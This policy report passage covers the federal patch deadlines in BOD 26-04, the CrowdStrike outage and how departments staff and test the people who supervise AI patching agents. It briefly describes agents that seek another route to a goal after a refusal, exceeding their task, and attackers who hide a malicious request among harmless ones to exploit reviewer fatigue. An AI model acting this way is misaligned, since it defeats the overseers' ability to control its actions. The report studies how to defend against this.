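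The deadlines are in calendar days. According to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), the countdown starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue or the agency finds it on a system, whichever comes first. CISA listed a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft, which large organisations use for payroll and staff records, on Friday 12 June with a due date of Monday 15 June. An agency whose security team worked only on weekdays would have lost most of that time.

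The deadlines also cover systems that a cloud company hosts for an agency. Cloud companies that miss the December deadline for FedRAMP's matching rules have until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan. FedRAMP will then revoke the certification of any that still haven't complied.

### What counts as fixing a flaw

Sources differ on what an agency can do instead of patching. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) reports that the directive accepts any action that eliminates the vulnerability, including isolating the system or uninstalling the software. Qualys sells tools for doing this. The law firm Wiley is more cautious. Its *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that CISA's answers to common questions treat the specific patch as the default, and that an agency that would have severe difficulty installing it is supposed to contact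 CISA. Wiley adds that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch.

Uninstalling the faulty software eliminates the flaw, but a firewall rule that blocks the known attack doesn't, because an attacker may find a way round it. An agency that relies on such a rule should ask CISA, before the three days run out, whether the rule is enough to meet the deadline.

Reducing exposure can change the deadline, because the directive's timelines change when the facts do. Tenable, which also sells security tools, calculated that taking a system off the public internet could move 76.7% of known flaws from the shorter deadlines to the next upgrade. But if a flaw is in the catalogue, is automatable and gives total control, those three factors still give the agency only three days, even on an internal system. Moving the tax portal behind a staff login would make an attack much harder but wouldn't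 give the engineers any more time.

### Whether three days is workable

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to three-day deadlines, which he expected to be frequent. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports his view and cites Verizon's annual study of breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. Wiley called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". Erik Nost, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that typically only large organisations have the resources to meet them.

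According to CISA, agencies can fix a few flaws faster if they stop rushing the rest. At one large agency it studied, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell under the three-day deadline, and about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity, said in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* that CISA chose three days over 24 hours because it believed agencies could manage three. He also offered help with triage and pointed to the 180 days agencies had to prepare. Smith (2026) reports in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* that CISA will reconsider the deadlines every fiscal year.

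The 1% figure is only partly reassuring because it doesn't measure the work of fixing the flaws. Three-day flaws are mostly on systems open to the public, which Qualys says need the most planning and testing. Several can also arrive together, as in the six days from 11 June, when CISA added four flaws with three-day due dates to its catalogue, all in different products. An agency that used several of those products would have had to run several emergency releases at once. Butera is probably right about a prepared agency with one urgent flaw, but Beardsley is probably right about a small agency with three.

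The 180 days end on 7 December 2026. By 5 December, CISA had announced no extension and published no compliance figures. Agencies have a poor record of complying with earlier directives. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75% of federal civilian agencies missed the deadline in a cloud security directive. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had no power to compel them. Agencies have a legal duty to comply, but for many the practical pressure will come from their own risk owners and Congress.

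### Seventy-two hours on one system

Suppose CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue at 4 p.m. on a Friday. The flaw affects the software that displays a US agency's tax portal, it has all four factors, and the vendor has already published a patch. The timetable below gives the agency until 4 p.m. on Monday. It follows the order in CISA's guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises by the hour, but the details are invented.

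| Hours | Work | Human decision | What the agency must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | An agent finds which servers run the faulty version. | An analyst confirms the match and declares an emergency. | Who is on call, and an accurate list of systems |
| 2–6 | Staff copy the servers' memory and logs, then add a firewall rule against the known attack. | The system owner decides whether the portal stays open. | Permission to copy evidence and add the rule, and who may close the portal |
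| 6–12 | The agent installs the patch on a test copy, repeats the attack and runs the tests. | An engineer judges whether the results are good enough. | A realistic test copy with accounts for unusual users |
| 12–13 | The engineer reports the results by phone. | The system owner or deputy approves the release. | Authority to approve without the change advisory board |
| 13–24 | Release tools patch one server, then three more, then the other six. | The engineer decides whether to continue after each stage. | Health-check thresholds and a tested rollback |
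| 24–48 | Analysts search the evidence for signs of an intruder. | The CISO decides whether to isolate or rebuild any servers. | A contract for outside forensic help, or an arrangement with CISA |
| 48–72 | Analysts write the triage report. | The authorizing official decides whether to escalate and what risk remains. | Who must hear about a breach, and how quickly |

Staff copy the evidence before they patch because restarting a server erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. CISA's guidance also warns that isolating a system too early can destroy evidence or alert the attacker. But copying ten servers could take longer than four hours. If criminals are breaking into similar portals that evening, the system owner may have to choose between keeping all the evidence and protecting taxpayers' records. A reasonable compromise would be to copy two servers first and then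 add the firewall rule. The agency should write a policy like this in advance so that the system owner doesn't have to devise one during the incident.

All the human decisions fit within the 72 hours, and most take minutes. Agencies lose time mainly by waiting for people. If nobody reads CISA's notice until 8 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have gone, and the remaining eight are too few to reach the first server on this timetable. If the release has to wait for a board that meets at 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the agency will be 18 hours past the deadline before it has patched anything. An out-of-date list of systems can cause as long a delay, because staff may spend the weekend finding out who runs the portal.

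The timetable puts the patch on every server within 24 hours, which leaves two days to recover if it fails. If the health checks find a fault at hour 20 and the software rolls back, the system owner can tighten the mitigation, ask the maker for a corrected patch and try again on Sunday. An agency that plans to release at hour 70 has no time for a second attempt, and its engineer will be under pressure to ignore a bad health check.

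AI speeds up the matching, testing and log searching, but it doesn't help when nobody answers the phone. An agency can easily test its response by sending its on-call staff a made-up notice one Friday evening and timing how long they take to reach someone who could approve a release.

### An update that customers could not delay

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small data file meant to help its security software recognise a new kind of attack. According to the company, the file made the software try to read a 21st piece of information when there were only 20. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

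CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received it but couldn't repair those that no longer started, so staff had to fix many of them by hand.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent data files like this one to everyone at once. Some customers had chosen to run an older version as a precaution, but they received the file anyway because the setting didn't cover data files. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they install them.

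A customer who had been able to hold the file for two hours would have been unaffected. But if a customer holds every such file, the software can't recognise the newest attacks in the meantime. A department can limit this exposure by letting updates go straight to ordinary office computers and holding them for a few hours on the machines that run public services. Whoever buys the software has to check that the supplier allows this for every kind of update, because an official with the authority to hold an update can't use it unless the product supports it.

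The outage also shows that health checks have to run somewhere other than the machine being updated. A crashed computer reports no errors, so a monitoring system that waits for error reports would miss the crash. The system should treat a lack of response as a failure and stop the release.

Qualys reports rollback rates below 0.1% across more than 40 million automated patches. This is good evidence that automation works for ordinary updates, particularly on laptops and office computers, which Qualys considers well suited to it. But a 0.1% rate would still mean 40,000 rollbacks, and it is hard to tell from an average whether failures happen one at a time or, as in July 2024, all in the same hour.

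### Public websites taken offline

In October 2026, attackers began exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many of the world's websites run on. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws* that the flaws could let an attacker take over a government web server without a password. US agencies had until Thursday 29 October to deal with them. When an exploited flaw gives total control of a public server, the directive requires a fix within three days and forensic triage, even if attackers can't automate the attack.

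Some European public bodies took websites offline. This protects a web server more reliably than any firewall rule, and a body that can't patch quickly may have no better choice. But it also cuts people off from the service, as an attack could. It is hard to judge whether these closures were mistakes. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the extent of successful attacks was still unclear on the day of the order, and officials had to decide without knowing it.

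The harm from closing a website depends heavily on what people use it for. A site that publishes press releases can close for a weekend with little harm. Closing a site where people apply for emergency housing could leave a family without shelter, unless they can reach someone by phone to apply. Closing a site without setting a condition for reopening it is a bigger problem than closing it in a hurry, because a closure that was right on Tuesday can become a mistake by Friday if staff have installed the patch but nobody has the authority to reopen the site.

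### Who may delay, mitigate or close

An official can do serious harm by too readily releasing an update or closing a service. A department should therefore let the person nearest the problem choose any of the safer options for a few hours, then pass the decision to increasingly senior staff the longer that option stays in place. The time limits below are examples.

| Choice | Who can act at once | Who decides whether it continues | Condition |
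|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a patch | Engineer on duty, for up to 12 hours | Risk owner | A written reason, a mitigation and a new date |
| Use a mitigation instead of a patch | System owner, until the deadline for the patch | Risk owner, after contacting CISA if the directive applies | An analyst has tried the attack against the mitigation |
| Close a public service | Engineer on duty, for up to 4 hours | System owner for the first day, then the risk owner | Another way for people to get help, and a condition for reopening |

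The engineer can delay a patch because they see the health checks first. The risk owner has to take over the decision within hours, since every delay leaves the public exposed to an attack. A delay also needs an end date so that the flaw isn't left open indefinitely by default. CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet Accessible Systems* is older than the directive but still offers a good model for planning a late fix. Its plan covers what is preventing the fix, what will reduce the danger in the meantime and what will remove the flaw.

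A junior engineer can reasonably be allowed to close a service for up to four hours at night, because the closure inconveniences few people and an intruder could copy a whole database in that time. On the last day for filing tax returns, however, a four-hour closure could make thousands of people late. The system owner could shorten the engineer's limit to 30 minutes on such days and stay by the phone. If the department has the power to extend the filing deadline, it should extend it by at least as long as the portal was closed.

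The CISO can advise on all three choices but shouldn't make them alone. A security official who would be blamed for a breach but not for an outage has a strong incentive to close the service too early and reopen it too late. A system owner whose performance targets count only the hours the service is available has the opposite incentive. The risk owner is better placed to decide because they are accountable for both breaches and outages.

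A central team that orders every department to patch or close a system should give departments a chance to object. For a patch, the team could have a few departments install it several hours before the rest, and let any of them halt the release by reporting a fault.

### Reviewing the choice afterwards

Reviewers tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. A risk owner's delay in patching looks reckless if an attacker gets in and sensible if nothing happens, although the department may only have been lucky. To reduce this bias, one reviewer who doesn't yet know the outcome could read the record of what the risk owner knew at the time and write down whether the decision was reasonable.

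Someone outside the official's line of management should do the review within about two weeks, while people still remember unrecorded details. The reviewer should ask when each person learned of the flaw, what choices they had, whether anyone considered the people who would lose the service, and how long each approval took. The approval times are often the most useful, because they can show that an official who formally had three days to decide actually had forty minutes.

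A department should also review at least a sample of the patches it released on time. If it reviews only delays and closures, officials will learn that releasing whatever arrives before the deadline is safest for their careers. An engineer who approved a patch at hour 71 after ignoring a failed health check made a bad decision, even if the portal kept working.

If the limits, the on-call list or the contract caused the problem, the review should end with a change to whichever was at fault. If engineers have closed the portal five times in a year and found no intruder, the threshold for closing may be too low. But it may be right if each closure lasted twenty minutes at 3 a.m. and staying open would have left taxpayers' bank details within reach of an attacker. The system owner can compare the hours of service lost with the reasons the engineers gave at the time, and decide whether to change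 the threshold for the next year.

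## Staffing, training and testing the supervisors

The jobs described so far depend on people staying alert. A reviewing developer has to spot one bad patch among thirty good ones, and an engineer has to be ready to doubt an agent at 3 a.m. after it has worked well for months. Research on automation suggests that many people can't do this reliably without help.

### Three ways supervision fails

Automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, can lead people to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow the system's advice when it is wrong (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). On the benefits website, a reviewer might never think about carers because the agent's summary doesn't mention them, or might approve a bad patch because an AI checker marked it correct.

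Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

People also lose skills they don't use. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice its operators get for the rare occasions when they have to take over. The best recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

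### A trial with planted errors

The strongest experiment on security staff concerns phishing emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups. Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, and another saw an AI agent's verdict and reasons for each email. The third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved.

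The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue, a false "safe" verdict on a dangerous email and a false "malicious" verdict on a harmless one. Analysts who saw the false "safe" verdict missed the dangerous email 46% of the time, while those working without AI missed it 17% of the time. They earned more for accurate answers, and Bono had told them that about one "safe" verdict in twenty would be wrong. The 46% comes from about 56 judgements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60%, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

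False "malicious" verdicts from the AI had no clear effect on analysts' error rate. Analysts who saw them were wrong 54% of the time, compared with 48% for analysts working without AI, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

The verdicts also helped analysts recognise safe emails. When the agent correctly called an email safe, 86% of analysts who saw its verdict agreed, compared with 65% of those working alone. At these rates, if one in a batch of twenty "safe" verdicts were wrong, showing the verdicts would prevent about four false alarms and cause about 0.3 extra missed threats. Bono, who works for Microsoft, the agent's maker, concludes that having people review the emails it calls safe has little benefit.

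That may be right for phishing, where a company has other defences, but it is riskier for a finding that could expose medical assessments. If a department wants people to check findings its AI has discarded, the trial suggests hiding the AI's verdict until they record their own.

### Developers who supervise coding agents

Reviewing code is similar to a patch reviewer's job. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed a visible check, and sometimes contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks, never produced evidence that could reveal the fault, or misread the evidence they had. A department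 needs its reviewers to catch these silent defects, since its tests should already have stopped the others.

People who review code carefully don't always supervise an agent's actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may see more incidents, but the result is still a reason not to rely on awareness training. The amount of autonomy developers gave their agents also depended more on the developer than on the task, which is a good reason for the risk owner to set the limits rather than whoever is on shift. The survey relied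 on volunteers' own accounts, so the 61% may not hold for government staff.

Approval requests are often too vague to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command but not what it would do. Someone asked to approve `python3 setup.py`, for example, can't tell what is inside the script.

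Some reviewers hardly read the patch. Iannone and colleagues discarded 26 of 119 responses to their patch experiment because the participants had wrongly answered most of the simple factual questions, such as how many methods the new code contained. The students among them were working for bonus points, so a department should expect better from its staff. But it could use the same check with little effort, by occasionally asking a reviewer a factual question about the patch they have just approved.

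### How well the evidence transfers

Experts may be less prone to automation bias than these results suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine paid members of the public to make unfamiliar judgements. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on an easy identification task 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the study can't show that training caused the gap.

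This is only limited reassurance, because the effect was still large in Bono's trial, where the participants were professionals paid to do a familiar task. None of these studies measured government staff reviewing security patches over months, when boredom would matter more than in a single session. A department therefore can't know how large the problem is among its own staff without measuring it.

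### Ben Green's argument

Citing people's poor record as supervisors, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person has some control over the final decision, though hardly anyone has checked whether that person can do the job. If they can't, the policy makes a faulty tool look acceptable without fixing its faults.

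Suppose 5% of an agent's patches would break something and reviewers catch a fifth of those. The other 4% of patches still go live and break something. If a minister tells a parliamentary committee that a person approves every patch, the committee may move on, when without that assurance it might have insisted on a better agent. The reviewer is also a convenient person to blame when a patch fails, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

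Supervisors may fail because departments design their jobs badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective supervisor: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough control over their own attention and behaviour, and intentions that fit the role. A tired reviewer lacks that control, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may lack those intentions, and better training would not fix either problem.

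Another approach is to give supervisors fewer but harder decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that letting its coding agent act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. Other tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Fewer requests leave more time for each decision, but sandboxing works only if the sandbox contains the agent. The remaining decisions are also more tiring, and supervisors get less routine practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says that checking finished output doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so fewer approvals should come with better monitoring while the agent works.

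The best reply is to test supervisors before relying on them. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which confirm that a supervisor and a stop button exist, with trials of whether supervisors notice bad output and correctly override it. Trials require expertise in running experiments, which many departments would have to borrow. Making this reply means accepting much of Green's case, since he also wanted agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works, and submit it for public review, before adopting an algorithm.

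Human supervisors should be easier to test in cyber defence than in many of the cases that concerned Green. A department can put a known fault in a patch and see whether the reviewer finds it, whereas when an algorithm advises a judge on bail, nobody may ever learn whether a detained person would have reoffended. If the department has never run such a test, Green's objection applies in full.

### Designing the job

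Neither Article 14 of the AI Act nor the US memorandum M-25-21 specifies what share of errors a supervisor must catch, so departments have to set their own standards. Job descriptions should list tasks that candidates can demonstrate, because a certificate in AI literacy doesn't show that someone can review a patch.

| Role | What the person must be able to do | How to check before appointment |
|---|---|---|
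| Security analyst | Confirm a flaw, and recognise a false one, without AI | Give them ten findings of known status on a test system |
| Reviewing developer | Explain the cause of a flaw and find what a patch breaks | Include patches that pass the tests but lock out some users |
| Engineer on duty | Read the agent's logs, halt it and restore the service | Run a night drill with a harmless forbidden action |
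| Risk owner | Compare an outage with a breach, and refuse a deadline | Present a case in which delay and release both do harm |

Training should use mistakes the department's own agent has made. It should also cover what agents do after a refusal, because they are designed to look for another way to reach their goal. If an engineer refuses a command to delete old logs, the agent may try to free up disk space by other means. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes how an agent can stay within its permissions while exceeding its task. The engineer may therefore have to forbid the goal as well as the command.

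Keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes about six people, because a week has 168 hours and an employee on a 37-hour contract is available for about 30 of them after leave, sickness and training. A department that lets its agent work only from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. needs 28 hours of cover a week, but should share the work between at least three people so that nobody works every night. Smaller bodies may need to share a rota. Night staff should mainly watch the agent, halt it when necessary and restore systems. Detailed patch reviews should wait until daytime unless a deadline prevents it.

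A department can set an initial limit on how many patches a reviewer assesses per shift by timing careful reviews when there is no queue. If each review takes 45 minutes and a reviewer spends five hours of a shift on them, the limit is six patches. At 20 minutes each, it would be 15. Software should stop sending patches to a reviewer who has reached the limit, because a limit that depends on reviewers refusing work will fail on the busiest days. The department should then lower the limit if reviewers catch fewer faults late in the shift.

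*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer with no ceiling on requests. The reviewer handles the first 25 perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by burying a malicious request among harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless requests gave the attack a 40% chance of success. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue rather than measuring it in people, so the exact numbers can't be used to set a real ceiling. A sudden surge in requests should still pause the agent and alert the engineer.

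**Independence from speed targets.** Reviewers shouldn't report to a manager whose appraisal depends on patching quickly. Small departments where everyone has the same manager could swap reviewers with another department for their riskiest patches. If a supplier provides the reviewers, the department shouldn't pay it for each patch they approve.

**Protection for refusing.** A refusal should stand unless the risk owner overrules it in writing, and managers should not count refusals against a reviewer. Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, the form encourages approval. Requiring a sentence of explanation for both would help.

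Half a day of practice without AI every two weeks would be a reasonable start. Analysts could look for a flaw in an unfamiliar service, and developers could write and test a patch by hand. One participant in the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Managers have to protect this time in the rota, since practice is the easiest thing to cancel when the queue is long. Regular practice would also help the department keep running after it withdraws the agent.

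### What governments have now

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, published the technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November 2026. The assessment lists a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles to using AI in cyber defence. It also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in attack or defence. A department therefore can't look up how good its agent is, so it is hard to know how many errors its supervisors should expect.

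GAO sets out sixteen policy options, none of which agencies have to adopt. They include requiring human authorisation for consequential actions that AI initiates, keeping a rule-based or manual fallback for critical functions, and restricting autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. The two workforce options are to maintain skills in current security practice and to strengthen AI expertise. These compete for the same training hours, and it would be a mistake to devote them all to AI, because a manual fallback works only if staff still know how to run it.

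Many agencies already have weaknesses in how they manage cyber staff. In early 2025, GAO made 23 recommendations to five large departments on managing these staff. Most of the five had not fully adopted all fifteen recommended workforce practices, according to Biometric Update's *GAO cybersecurity workforce management falls short impacting security across the board*. One reason was that individual bureaus managed their own staff, which made department-wide planning difficult.

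Staff cuts have made some officials doubt that they can supervise AI closely. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, who said at an event in October that "we just don’t have the resources anymore". Rojas would let agents work without a person in the loop only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had strong network defences and continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop.

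Rojas's approach is more honest than appointing a reviewer with no time to review. It is reasonable for reversible, low-risk work, provided the agency has tested the technical limits, but it goes too far for login or payments code. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical operations. An agency that can't staff the review of changes to login or payments code should not let its agent make them.

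Hiring and training are starting to change. In GovCIO Media's *Agencies Push for AI-Enabled Cyber Workforce to Counter Threats*, one US official says he would rather put candidates on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks, than rely on their résumés. This suits supervisors because the range can include a misbehaving AI agent. The State Department now gives new foreign service officers a module on using AI, according to Will, but such general training wouldn't prepare anyone to stop a patching agent.

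The UK's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three government cyber security roles was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The Government Cyber Action Plan promised a dedicated cyber profession to recruit and train specialists, but no published UK plan appears to set out how many people will supervise defence agents or what they must be able to do. A comparison of the US, UK and Australia by Social Cyber found that research on AI's effect on the cyber workforce is early and short of data. Departments planning rotas will therefore have to rely largely on their own measurements.

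### Planting faulty patches

The most direct test of a reviewer is to put patches with known faults in their queue and count how many they reject. The altered patches that passed the department's automatic tests are ideal for this. One example is a patch that leaves the ownership check out of the print view of the letters page.

The queue also needs correct patches, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing every patch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble and decides when they justify stepping in. The department should therefore count both missed faults and refusals of correct patches.

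If a reviewer catches 27 of 30 planted faults, the measured catch rate is 90%, but with so few faults the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 73% to 98%. Even a perfect score would not rule out a miss rate of about 10%, because a reviewer who misses one fault in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9^30).

A department should plan for the lowest catch rate in the range. In the earlier example of 200 patches, 6 defective ones passed the tests and reached reviewers. On average, reviewers would miss about 0.6 of them at a 90% catch rate and about 1.6 at 73%.

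Testing with more faults gives a more precise estimate. Catching 60 out of 60 would suggest a miss rate below about 5%. If five reviewers each received 30 faults and together caught 135 of the 150, the team's plausible catch rate would be about 84% to 94%. But a team average can hide a weak reviewer. If four of them caught 29 each, the fifth caught only 19, or 63%. The department should also check which kinds of fault people missed, because three misses out of 30 are more worrying if all three involved carers' accounts.

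People also search better when they expect to find something. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when one bag in a hundred did. A test day full of faulty patches would overstate how well reviewers catch faults in ordinary work. Spreading the test faults through ordinary work is better, though one planted fault in a shift of 18 patches would still raise the share of faulty patches from about 3% to 8%.

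The test itself needs safeguards:

- The release system must block every planted patch, even if the reviewer approves it.
- Staff should know that the department plants faults, but not when or where.
- Someone outside the review team should keep the list, where neither reviewers nor the agent can see it.
- The tester should tell the reviewer the result the same day, and stop planting during an emergency.

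Ghanem recommends keeping such test sets secret and rotating them, since anyone who learns the set can prepare for it. Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. Ghanem cites research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in which automation bias affected experts as well as novices and was hard to reduce through training, but vigilance recovered when the machine's reliability varied.

### What to measure

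The approval rate is easy to collect but reveals little about how well a reviewer judges patches. Of the 186 patches that reached reviewers in the earlier example, 180 were good. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, but so would a reviewer who rejected six good patches and approved all six bad ones. Someone who approved every patch without reading it would have a rate of 100%. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), analysts in a security operations centre reused an AI companion's output in more than 90% of cases. The researchers associate growing trust with analysts shaping the tool to their needs, which may be right, but the reuse rate alone can't show whether the output was correct.

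| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted faults | Whether reviewers notice known errors | Real faults may be subtler, and reviewers may learn the tester's style |
| Needless refusals | Whether caution is delaying good patches | The rate is also low if reviewers approve everything |
| Approval rate | How often reviewers accept the agent's work | A high rate may mean good patches or no checking |
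| Refusals compared with the agent's known error rate | Whether reviewers refuse about as often as they should | They may refuse the wrong patches |
| Review time | Whether people had time to read | An open window isn't reading, and an average hides a rush at the end of a shift |
| Decisions per shift | Whether the ceiling holds | A team can bundle twenty patches into one approval |
| Catch rate without AI | Whether skills are lasting | Old or familiar exercises make people look better |
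| Time to halt in drills | Whether stop authority works | Staff may know that a drill is coming |

A department should publish the number of cases behind each rate, so readers can tell 9 out of 10 from 900 out of 1,000. It should also report results for the riskiest patches separately, because a good average on library updates could hide poor results on login code.

The risk owner should set the pass mark before the first test, so that a poor result can't influence it. If reviewers fall short, the department should first check whether they had enough time and information, then retest with a lower ceiling or better evidence. Until they pass, the agent may propose patches of that kind, but they should go live only after a second, independent review. If that isn't enough, developers should write those patches themselves.
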